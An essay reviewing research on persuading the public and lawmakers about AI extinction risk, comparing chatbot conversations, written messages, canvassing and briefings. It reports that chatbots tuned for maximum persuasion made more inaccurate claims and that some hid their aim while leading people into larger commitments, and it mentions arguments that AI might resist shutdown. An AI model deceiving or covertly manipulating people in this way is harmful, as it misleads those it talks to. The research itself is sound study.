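Even an excellent discussion can include only a tiny part of the population. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* estimates that an assembly of 50 to 250 people costs £150,000 to £750,000. That is £3,000 a member (about $3,900 at $1.30 to the pound) if the smallest assembly costs the least and the largest costs the most. Only some of that money goes to the members. Involve's budget for a local assembly of about 50 people includes £20,000 to £30,000 for recruiting them and for costs such as a gift of about £75 a day. Boulder, Colorado, pays more, at $1,000 a member, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*.

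Advertising is much cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared campaign videos with chatbots instructed to persuade. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, so the results may not carry over to AI risk. In an experiment on immigration, the video and the chatbot each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point effect to estimate the cost of persuading one person outside a survey.

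| Method | Cost per viewing, conversation or member | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting by advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruiting by advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| Citizens' assembly | About $3,900 | Not comparable |

The chatbots look cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues discounted the advertisement's effect but not the chatbots'. Survey participants had to watch the video, and people pay less attention to a real advertisement, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. This reduced the video's effect from one person in 20 to one in 2,000, while the chatbot's stayed at one in 20. At five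 cents a viewing, influencing one person with the video would therefore cost $100.

If the median expert was right, the advertisement would cost only about $7 per person persuaded. It would be cheaper than every chatbot in the table if it kept more than about 2% of its effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. Some difference is reasonable, since people who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start. But the table is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

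The researchers mention door-to-door canvassing but don't estimate its cost. If a doorstep conversation also had a 5-point effect, it would have to cost less than $5 for the cost per person persuaded to be below $100. A canvasser earning $20 an hour would need to finish more than four conversations an hour, before counting training and travel. Using volunteers would lower the cost.

The money spent on one assembly member would persuade 39 people through advertising at $100 per person, or more than 500 at $7. This is a strong argument against using assemblies to change public opinion one member at a time. But the cost per member can mislead, because members, like jurors, act on behalf of everyone else. Even a £750,000 assembly costs only about a penny for each person in Britain, and whether that is good value depends on whether the government takes the assembly's recommendations seriously.

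### What cheap AI conversation changes

Running the chatbot cost about five cents a conversation, the same as showing someone the advertisement once. Almost all the other costs came from finding people willing to talk. When Chen and colleagues offered a $1 reward, 8,253 people saw the offer and only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

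So one-way messages are no longer the only affordable way to reach a very large audience. A small organisation can use a chatbot to answer each person's questions separately, if people take part. Many people already use chatbots for other things. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the main ones had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Campaigners pay nothing to recruit people who ask one of these chatbots about AI risk, but they don't control the answers. The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may well be more persuasive.

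Even if chatbots make conversation cheap, dialogue may not be, because it also requires experts to take in what people tell them. Participants in the experiments typically typed about 90 words, so 1.1 million conversations would contain about 100 million words from the public, far more than any panel could read. An AI system could sort them into common questions and objections for very little money, but experts would still have to decide whether any of the objections should change their own views.

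### The argument from clarity

A warning has to be clear enough for people to notice and remember. If experts invite every objection, the audience may conclude that nobody knows anything. AI companies and their allies can also pay people to keep finding new objections. Campaigners have some reason to worry about the effect of objections, since people's estimates of the risk fell in a small test by AI Impacts when they saw counterarguments.

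MIRI's 2024 strategy is the most explicit defence of plain warning. Its stated aim is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI fears that ordinary politics would weaken any law into an ineffective compromise unless policymakers understood that their own children would die. Its communications manager rejected frequent advice to be more diplomatic, writing that other groups already were, and that many people in them agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI also believes that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate the drastic measures it wants. It accepts that some people may discount what it says or stop inviting it.

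Soares argues that cautious messages can look suspicious, and gives the example of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on AI safety. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, and asks why anyone who expected AI to kill everybody would propose so little. Some politicians who opposed AI regulation talked about competition with China or about protecting big companies from new rivals, which Soares takes as a sign that they hadn't understood the danger. A friend who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

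Soares's better evidence comes from early readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals whom the authors approached, five praised it strongly, one had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave qualified praise. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted precautions. This response is impressive for such a blunt book. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Recommending a book is much easier than supporting a worldwide shutdown. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says that it seems early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

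These arguments are mostly about candour, and people can be candid while still taking questions. The book's website answers objections at length and invites readers to submit more. Well-funded opponents will raise objections without being invited, as the arguments about China show, and refusing to discuss them would mainly prevent the audience from hearing a reply.

A clear message may also express more certainty than the evidence supports. One reader of MIRI's strategy agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous but rejected the claim that catastrophe is more than 80% likely without a global pause. MIRI may believe something close to that, so stating it plainly is honest. But someone who hears only from MIRI won't learn that most AI researchers put the risk far lower.

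### Did the movement neglect the public?

Many people worried about AI spent years talking mainly to each other, and in 2026 they argued online about whether this had been a mistake. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) describes communication as a simple process in which campaigners get people's attention and then inform them. Alfour works with ControlAI, which uses advertisements to get the public's attention and cold emails to get politicians' attention. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords.

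This is a considerable achievement for a message that some of Alfour's colleagues in the movement had advised against. It shows that talking openly about extinction doesn't necessarily drive politicians away. But it is weaker evidence for one-way communication, because lawmakers can ask questions at a briefing before they decide whether to sign.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a related argument, that good safety practices already exist but governments don't enforce them because awareness is low. But the post also says most people who shape AI policy don't believe the problem exists. An email can inform someone who hasn't heard of the danger, but a policymaker who knows the argument and rejects it will need an answer to their specific objection.

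Others thought the movement had talked to the public in the wrong way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that much of the movement's outside communication had centred on catastrophe, and questions whether this moves people who aren't already involved. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue for starting with jobs and children. Soares replies that people will notice when campaigners lead with problems the campaigners themselves consider secondary, and that laws against deepfakes won't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

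By autumn 2026, after warnings from inside AI companies and several incidents involving rogue AI, MIRI was telling readers that "the global conversation on AI has begun". Most Americans were by then concerned about the danger but gave other issues priority. Plain warnings had made more sense as a first step when hardly anyone had heard of the danger.

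## Does a conversation persuade better than a message with the same content?

Campaigners who warn people about AI through chatbots or doorstep visits usually assume that a conversation persuades better than a leaflet. In a conversation, people can say which part they don't believe, and the persuader can answer. Experiments on other subjects modestly support this assumption. In the two most useful ones, a conversation moved people about three points further than a written message on a 100-point scale, although in one of them the gap could have been due to chance. The message alone moved people roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as far as the conversation did.

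### Why researchers use a chatbot as the persuader

A fair comparison of a conversation and a message changes only the format. That is hard with human persuaders, who get tired, improvise, and come across differently in person than on paper. A language model can write a message for one group and hold a conversation with another, defending the same position under similar instructions, and researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to the two groups. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, liken such a model to a very well-trained confederate, an actor who works for the experimenter.

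This comparison is the cleanest available test of form, but it tests interactive persuasion rather than dialogue, because nothing a participant types can change the chatbot's goal. If conversation persuades better than a message, that shows people are easier to persuade when they can reply, but not what happens when the expert might be persuaded too.

The experiments also only partly succeed in keeping the content the same. A conversation nearly always takes longer than a message and often contains more facts, and the persuader learns what the other person thinks. Learning this is a real advantage of conversation, but the extra length isn't, because a leaflet can be made longer too.

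### The evidence for conversation

The best evidence that conversation is more persuasive comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a language model meant to move them towards a particular position, and then rated the statements again. They could leave after two turns without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of having a conversation.

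Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading its message, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7.2 points and the conversation by about 10.1. With the later model GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%, which implies about 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. That would leave about four of the original ten points, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. These figures are only for conversations, so they don't show whether the advantage over a written message also lasted.

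The models were most persuasive when they supplied facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them one of eight instructions at random. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to draw out the user's views and listen to them before arguing did worse than those given no strategy. This is evidence against the idea that conversation persuades because people feel heard.

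Conversations might persuade better only because they contain more facts. Across the eight instructions the researchers compared, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to explain a gap of 2.94 points. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, although those with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may well have contained more. The number of facts therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

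The most persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

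The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, more of its claims were wrong, but it was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones. Still, a campaign that tuned a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible about AI risk might shift opinion by several points and also mislead many of the people it talked to, in private conversations where nobody else could correct the errors.

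### One message against a conspiracy theory

An earlier study found that conversations with AI could considerably weaken belief in conspiracy theories, even though believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran new experiments that removed possible causes of this effect one at a time, including the conversation itself.

In the test of conversation, 903 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model summarized each belief in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average was 80.7. One group then had a conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory. Another received a single message that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to the belief they had described. The control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats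 or dogs make better companions.

| Group | People | Average fall in belief | Ended below 50, of those who began above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 336 | 14.6 points | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 points | 16.8% |
| Unrelated conversation | 203 | 1.4 points | 1.5% |

After adjusting for the control group and for how strongly people believed at the start, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect. The plausible range runs from 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added a good deal or nothing. Dropout adds a little more uncertainty, because about 5% of the conversation group left before giving a final rating, compared with less than 1% of the message group. If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the gap between the two groups would shrink from 2.8 points to about 2.2.

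Taking away the facts weakened the effect far more. In a separate experiment with 1,290 people, the ordinary conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The AI instead used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people with theories about the 11 September attacks to think of the victims and first responders.

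None of the other changes made a detectable difference. The researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, the AI informed people without trying to persuade them, or kept its replies short, which roughly halved the number of words. The AI still had an effect in every version. But these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the total effect, so rapport or length could still have contributed modestly.

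Like a conversation, the single message responded to what participants had already written about their beliefs and reasons, which a book or an advertisement can't do. The experiment therefore suggests that persuaders can skip most of the back-and-forth, but it doesn't show whether they can skip asking people what they think. Testing that would have required another group who received a standard message about their theory, with no reference to their own reasons.

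### Two results that nearly agree

The results of these two sets of experiments look much alike when all the effects are expressed in points relative to a control group, although the researchers' conclusions seem to conflict. One group concludes that conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message, and the other that a large effect doesn't require conversation.

| Experiment | Message | Conversation | Gap | Message's share of the conversation's effect |
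|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 66% |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 79% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from sample size. The British experiments were large enough to establish a gap of three points. The conspiracy experiment had about 350 people in each of its two main groups and could reliably detect only a gap of at least 4.6 points. The shares from the British experiments, 71% and 66%, also fall within the conspiracy experiment's range of 58% to 101%. The most reasonable conclusion from the two together is that conversation has a small advantage, but a good message achieves most of the same effect.

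### Smaller comparisons

Other researchers found less of an advantage, or none. Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background and views
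- a six-turn conversation in which it made direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the interviewer offers no arguments and asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

The two messages and the direct conversation did about equally well, with effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 points, although the researchers had expected both conversations to beat both messages. The interview, which they had expected to do best, was often the weakest and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers also had a model write a one-sentence summary of the main argument each participant saw, and the summaries were similar across the formats. This makes the study a better test of form than one that compares a long conversation with a short message without comparing their content.

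These experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have detected a three-point advantage for conversation. They could easily have missed a 41% advantage, because 41% of a 2.5-point effect is only about one point. The results would be compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues if conversation multiplies the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount to it. But the messages sometimes did slightly better than the conversation, so the results don't suggest a smaller advantage either.

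In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran an experiment in Hebrew with 200 people on five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Some participants discussed the questions with a person or a bot on the messaging app Telegram, and others read a paragraph on each question written by a person or a bot. In groups of 50 people each, participants changed 19.2% of their answers (48 of 250) after talking with a bot and 18.4% (46 of 250) after reading a bot's paragraphs.

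Havin and Kleinman take this as evidence that the format doesn't matter, but the groups were far too small to show that. A 99.9% confidence interval for the share of answers that people changed after talking with the bot runs from 0.8% to 37.5%. No group simply answered the questions twice, so people may have changed some answers just because they had thought again. The researchers also didn't control how many arguments came up in a conversation, so some participants may have heard many more than others.

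The human pairs in the same experiment came closer to a dialogue than anything else in this research. They were asked to discuss all five questions but had no instructions to win, so each person could change the other's mind. Participants changed 23.6% of their answers (59) after talking with another person and 21.2% (53) after reading another person's paragraphs. The difference is too small to mean much, but a larger version of the experiment could test whether two-way influence makes people more willing to reconsider.

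*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest control over facts. Its 43 participants received the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. In the chatbot and game conditions, software tracked which facts had come up and steered the model towards the rest.

After the chat, 79% of participants said that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. But only 29% in each group said they were more likely to act. A day later, the chat group remembered an average of 2.9 out of five facts and the essay group 2.1, though that difference could easily have been chance. Campaigns about AI extinction struggle most to make the issue salient, so the effect on importance would be valuable if it held up. The evidence for it is weak, because each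 of these two groups had only 14 people and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed.

The game is a warning against relying on interactivity, because people who can type replies don't necessarily have any influence on what matters to them. It took the longest and involved the most turns, but only 14% of its players said the topic had become more important. Several thought the story was unrealistic because everything they tried went smoothly.

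### Stories on the doorstep

Human persuaders can also do things that chatbots can't, such as talk about their own lives. In deep canvassing, campaigners go from door to door, ask people about their experiences and listen without judging them. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested such conversations in three field experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters.

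The first experiment concerned unauthorised immigrants and took place before the 2018 midterm elections. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. They avoided criticising voters' hostile remarks. They then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. In the short version, canvassers left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments. A third group of voters had a brief chat about something else.

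The full version reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. Voters in this group strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies, compared with 29% among those who had only the unrelated chat. These averages include people who opened the door but then declined to talk, so the effect on people who had the conversation was somewhat larger. Arguments alone had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which Kalla and Broockman could not distinguish from zero.

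Both versions were conversations, so this experiment can't show whether a conversation persuades better than a leaflet. It does show that a face-to-face conversation with the wrong content can achieve almost nothing. The full version took 11 minutes on average and the short one five, so the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the time with other material would have made the comparison unclear in a different way, and that longer conversations weren't more effective in their second experiment.

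That second experiment, about prejudice against transgender people, raises doubts about how much the exchange itself matters. Some canvassers showed voters a video on a phone, in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets and other customers had stepped in. These canvassers discussed the video but were not supposed to tell their own stories or ask for the voter's. Other canvassers showed and discussed the video, told their own stories and asked for the voter's. Both versions had an effect of 0.08, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a real difference. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone, and the effect was 0.04.

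A later experiment, described in *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers had video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers decided at random whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

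Roni Porat, one of the researchers, says in BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) that this challenges a basic assumption about dialogue across divides. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also tried to separate the ingredients of deep canvassing, and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone from the group in question. If most of the persuasion comes from the story, a film or a book might achieve much of the same effect. But nobody in these experiments watched a video alone at home, so a person at the door or on the screen may have been necessary to get people's attention.

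### Why the results differ

Facts were essential in the conspiracy experiments, while in door-to-door canvassing, arguments without stories had no effect. The topics probably explain much of this difference. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence bears on it directly, whereas someone who dislikes immigrants may accept every factual correction and still dislike them. The canvassers also had only a few minutes of prepared talking points, while the AI made about 26 factual claims in an average conversation, tailored to that person's beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that human persuaders might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

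The comparisons between conversations and messages differ in other ways.

| Study | Topic and starting views | Did both formats contain the same facts? | Advantage of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Many political issues, mixed views | Not matched | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories, mostly strong believers | Not matched | 2.8 points, possibly none |
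| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration and schools, people who disagreed with the AI's position | Similar main arguments | None detected |
| Havin and Kleinman | Israeli policy, divided views | Not matched | Two more changed answers out of 250 |
| Alavi and colleagues | Recycling and transport, mostly people already in favour | Same five facts | Topic seemed more important, but no clear effect on beliefs or plans |

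The studies that matched the content more closely found no clear advantage for conversation in changing beliefs. This suggests that conversation persuades better in other studies partly because it includes extra material. But the recycling and transport study was tiny, and the experiments on immigration and schools could have missed a modest advantage.

None of the studies matched the two formats for length. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, so the British participants who had a conversation spent perhaps nine times as long on the issue as those who read a message. The conspiracy experiments are evidence against length as the explanation, because belief fell at least as much when the AI kept its replies short (13.8 points) as when it didn't. But the shorter replies still contained about 18 factual claims per conversation, so those participants still received plenty of evidence.

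Tailoring can mean fitting a message to someone's age and political party or answering the reasons they have given. In the British experiments, information about the person added only about 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages tailored to people's backgrounds did no better than generic ones. Replying to someone's own reasons may be more persuasive, which would help explain why a single message worked so well against conspiracy theories. But the models in the British experiments sometimes had people's written reasons too, and it isn't clear that this made them much more persuasive.

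Starting views also affect how far people can move. Believers in conspiracy theories began at about 81 out of 100, which left a lot of room for their belief to fall. In the British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Comparing effect sizes across topics can therefore be misleading, and the difference between formats within a single experiment is a better guide.

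### The missing experiment on AI extinction risk

None of these experiments concerned the risk of human extinction from AI, so their results may not apply to it. An AI arguing against a conspiracy theory can usually cite many established facts. One arguing that advanced AI might kill everyone can cite real incidents and warnings, but if it is honest, it also has to say that experts disagree about how large the danger is. Many of the people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement did so because of their priorities, which facts about AI may not change.

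A good experiment would first ask participants how large they think the risk is and why, then randomly assign them to one of five groups. The first group would discuss the risk with an AI that argues it is serious. Each person in the second group would read a transcript of one of those conversations. The transcript would contain the same facts and arguments at the same length, so any difference between these two groups would come from being able to take part. The third group would read a short standard message, the fourth would get a single reply to the reasons they gave, and the fifth would talk about something unrelated.

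Comparing the transcript with the short message would show how much the extra material matters. Comparing the single reply with a standard message of the same length would show how much it helps to answer people's own reasons. Half of the people in each of the first four groups should also see the best counterarguments, because a message that works only when nobody objects isn't much use in public. The researchers would need to check that the AI's claims were accurate, and ask people a month later how likely they think extinction is and how they rank it against other issues. They could also measure whether people take any action, as other researchers did in 2026 experiments with petitions.

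All of this would still be interactive persuasion. To test dialogue, researchers would need to have another group talk with human experts who were free to change their own minds, and survey the experts before and after too. A comparison group could talk with the same experts under instructions to stick to their message. If the public's views changed equally in both groups but the experts' views changed only in the first, dialogue would have had an effect that measures of public persuasion can't detect.

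The experiment would also have to be large. The conspiracy study needed about 350 people in each group to detect a gap of 4.6 points. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, so detecting a gap of 2.9 points would take about 880 people in each group if answers about AI vary as much as answers about conspiracies. But in the AI Impacts poll, reading one argument for AI risk raised the average estimate by only 1.3 points. If conversation were 41% more effective, it would add about half a point, which could take around 26,000 people in each group to detect. Researchers would do better to find a stronger message first and then test whether conversation improves on it.

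## Does either approach change what people do?

Most experiments on persuasion end when participants rate their agreement, but campaigners against extinction risk need people to act. Citizens can sign petitions, give money, write to lawmakers or vote on the issue, lawmakers can back legislation, and AI researchers can change what they work on. In experiments on other subjects, conversations have led people to sign petitions and give to charity. On AI risk, about half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed went on to support its campaign, and some AI researchers said that an interview had led them to do something new at work. But none of this research compared a conversation with a written message making the same case, so it can't show which gets more people to act.

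### Getting people to sign real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, one in September 2025 and the other in March 2026. Each experiment used eight real petitions, with ten different ones across the two. Topics included child poverty, pig farming and nuclear war, but not extinction risk from AI.

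Participants first rated how much they supported one petition and the organisation behind it. Most then had a text conversation with an AI model, which tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

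| Outcome, compared with the control group | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 points more | 19.7 points more |
| Chose the petition's organisation over another charity | 11.3 points more | 6.1 points more |
| Share of their own bonus donated | 4.9 points more | Not measured |
| Clicks in a repetitive task that raised money, out of 100 | 2.3 more | Not measured |

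In the second experiment, roughly one in five people signed a petition who would not have signed after a neutral chat. That is a large effect for a seven-minute chat, but signing took little effort. The clicking task took more effort, and its result was the least reliable. That result came partly from the child poverty petition and was not statistically significant without it.

The researchers also paid people to take part, so participants had a reason to stay for the conversation. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot and found that most people never start such a conversation outside a survey.

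Because the control group read nothing about the petition, the experiments can't show that conversation was necessary. A leaflet might have produced as many signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found their own effects similar to, and often larger than, those of direct messages and face-to-face canvassing. But those experiments differed widely in subjects and settings, so the comparison is rough.

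### Persuasion and mobilisation

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose in perfect step, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

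One of those strategies, supplying facts and evidence, had worked best in earlier experiments on opinion. It was again among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Having people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. Letting the model choose among all the strategies as it went along worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

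The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare types of conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on whether that person signs. The result for information is firmer, since each strategy had about 1,000 participants. The first experiment also found that facts about the issue increased support for the petition almost three times as much as other instructions did, but got no more signatures. Facts did still move people to act, and the rise of 16.2 points is substantial, though somewhat smaller than the rise from most of the alternatives.

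Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results with a distinction from political science between persuasion, which changes the minds of people who are not yet convinced, and mobilisation, which prompts action from people who already agree. In their data, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and signing rose mainly among people who had. The researchers checked that the smaller change in supporters' opinions wasn't simply because their ratings had no room to rise. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

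If the distinction holds for AI risk, people who doubt that an AI system could escape human control need an explanation. Another explanation may do little for the quarter of American voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. They might respond better to a specific request, such as to sign a petition or attend a meeting. But signing a petition takes a minute, whereas choosing a candidate for their position on AI may mean passing over one with a better plan for health care. No experiment has shown that the techniques that get people to sign a petition would also change how they vote.

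Some of these techniques also fit badly with dialogue. A model that hides its purpose while leading someone into larger and larger commitments isn't set up to revise its own position, and the person may feel used after finding out. But a campaign could openly ask people to plan what they will do, and planning did nearly as well as the best strategy.

### Donations, and whether the effect lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of experiments, in which an AI model competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They and the model held text conversations with members of the public, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control group that had a neutral chat,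 people gave about 21 pence more after talking with the AI and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The canvassers usually work face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

The model in the donation experiment relied on facts about what a donation achieves for the charity, whereas the facts that got the fewest signatures in the petition experiments were about the issue itself. Whether a conversation contains information may therefore matter less than whether the information shows that acting is worthwhile. The donation experiment tested only one strategy, so it can't show that these facts worked better than an emotional appeal would have.

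When the researchers gave the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In three related experiments on political issues, the AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points at first to 1.9 points when the researchers surveyed people again, typically ten months later.

Fading interest matters less for some actions than for others. A donation or signature still counts if the person loses interest the next day. Voting on an issue requires someone to still care about it on election day, and changing careers requires them to care for years. A single conversation is therefore better suited to getting a signature than to making an issue a lasting political priority. Organisations can follow up on the first action by asking for more, as the petition groups could by emailing everyone who signed.

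### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers could reduce the risk more directly than most people, by working to make AI safe. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented each researcher with arguments that advanced AI might not do what its designers intended and might resist being switched off, then asked what they thought of the arguments.

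Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the AI researchers two yes-or-no questions. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had caused them to take new action at work. Those percentages correspond to about 42 and 12 researchers, respectively.

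This is impressive for an hour's conversation with busy specialists. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT's release that November, so the answers don't reflect the public alarm that followed. But there was no comparison group of researchers who had read the same arguments or had no interview, and some of those interviewed might have changed their work anyway. They were also answering their interviewer and may have wanted to be polite. And the question didn't distinguish between reading a paper and starting a new research programme.

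The interviews also give some reason to doubt that agreement leads to action. Whether a researcher found the arguments valid did not predict whether they later reported a new action, though a dozen people are too few to rule out a connection. Of the 55 researchers who discussed the possibility of working on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, 13 were potentially interested. None of these 13 later reported a new action, which Gates calls strange. One explanation is that the actions others took were smaller than a change of research field.

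Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need incentives or a more specific research question. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or that the problem wasn't theirs to address. Gates concluded that people who present the arguments should also offer concrete projects close to what a researcher already does. This resembles the lesson of the petition experiments, since the interested researchers lacked a manageable next step.

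Gates asked open questions and learned from the answers, so the interviews were closer to dialogue than a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade. But the published advice is mostly about how to interest more researchers in alignment. For example, 17 of the researchers worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals. The advice is to explain the difference more clearly, not to reconsider which problem deserves more attention.

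### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI's meetings with British politicians are the best-documented attempt to turn conversations about extinction into political action. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to support a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had done so, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). Among parliamentarians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

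ControlAI supplied the figures. Two members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. Outsiders can fairly easily check the names on a public statement, but not how many people attended a briefing and declined to sign.

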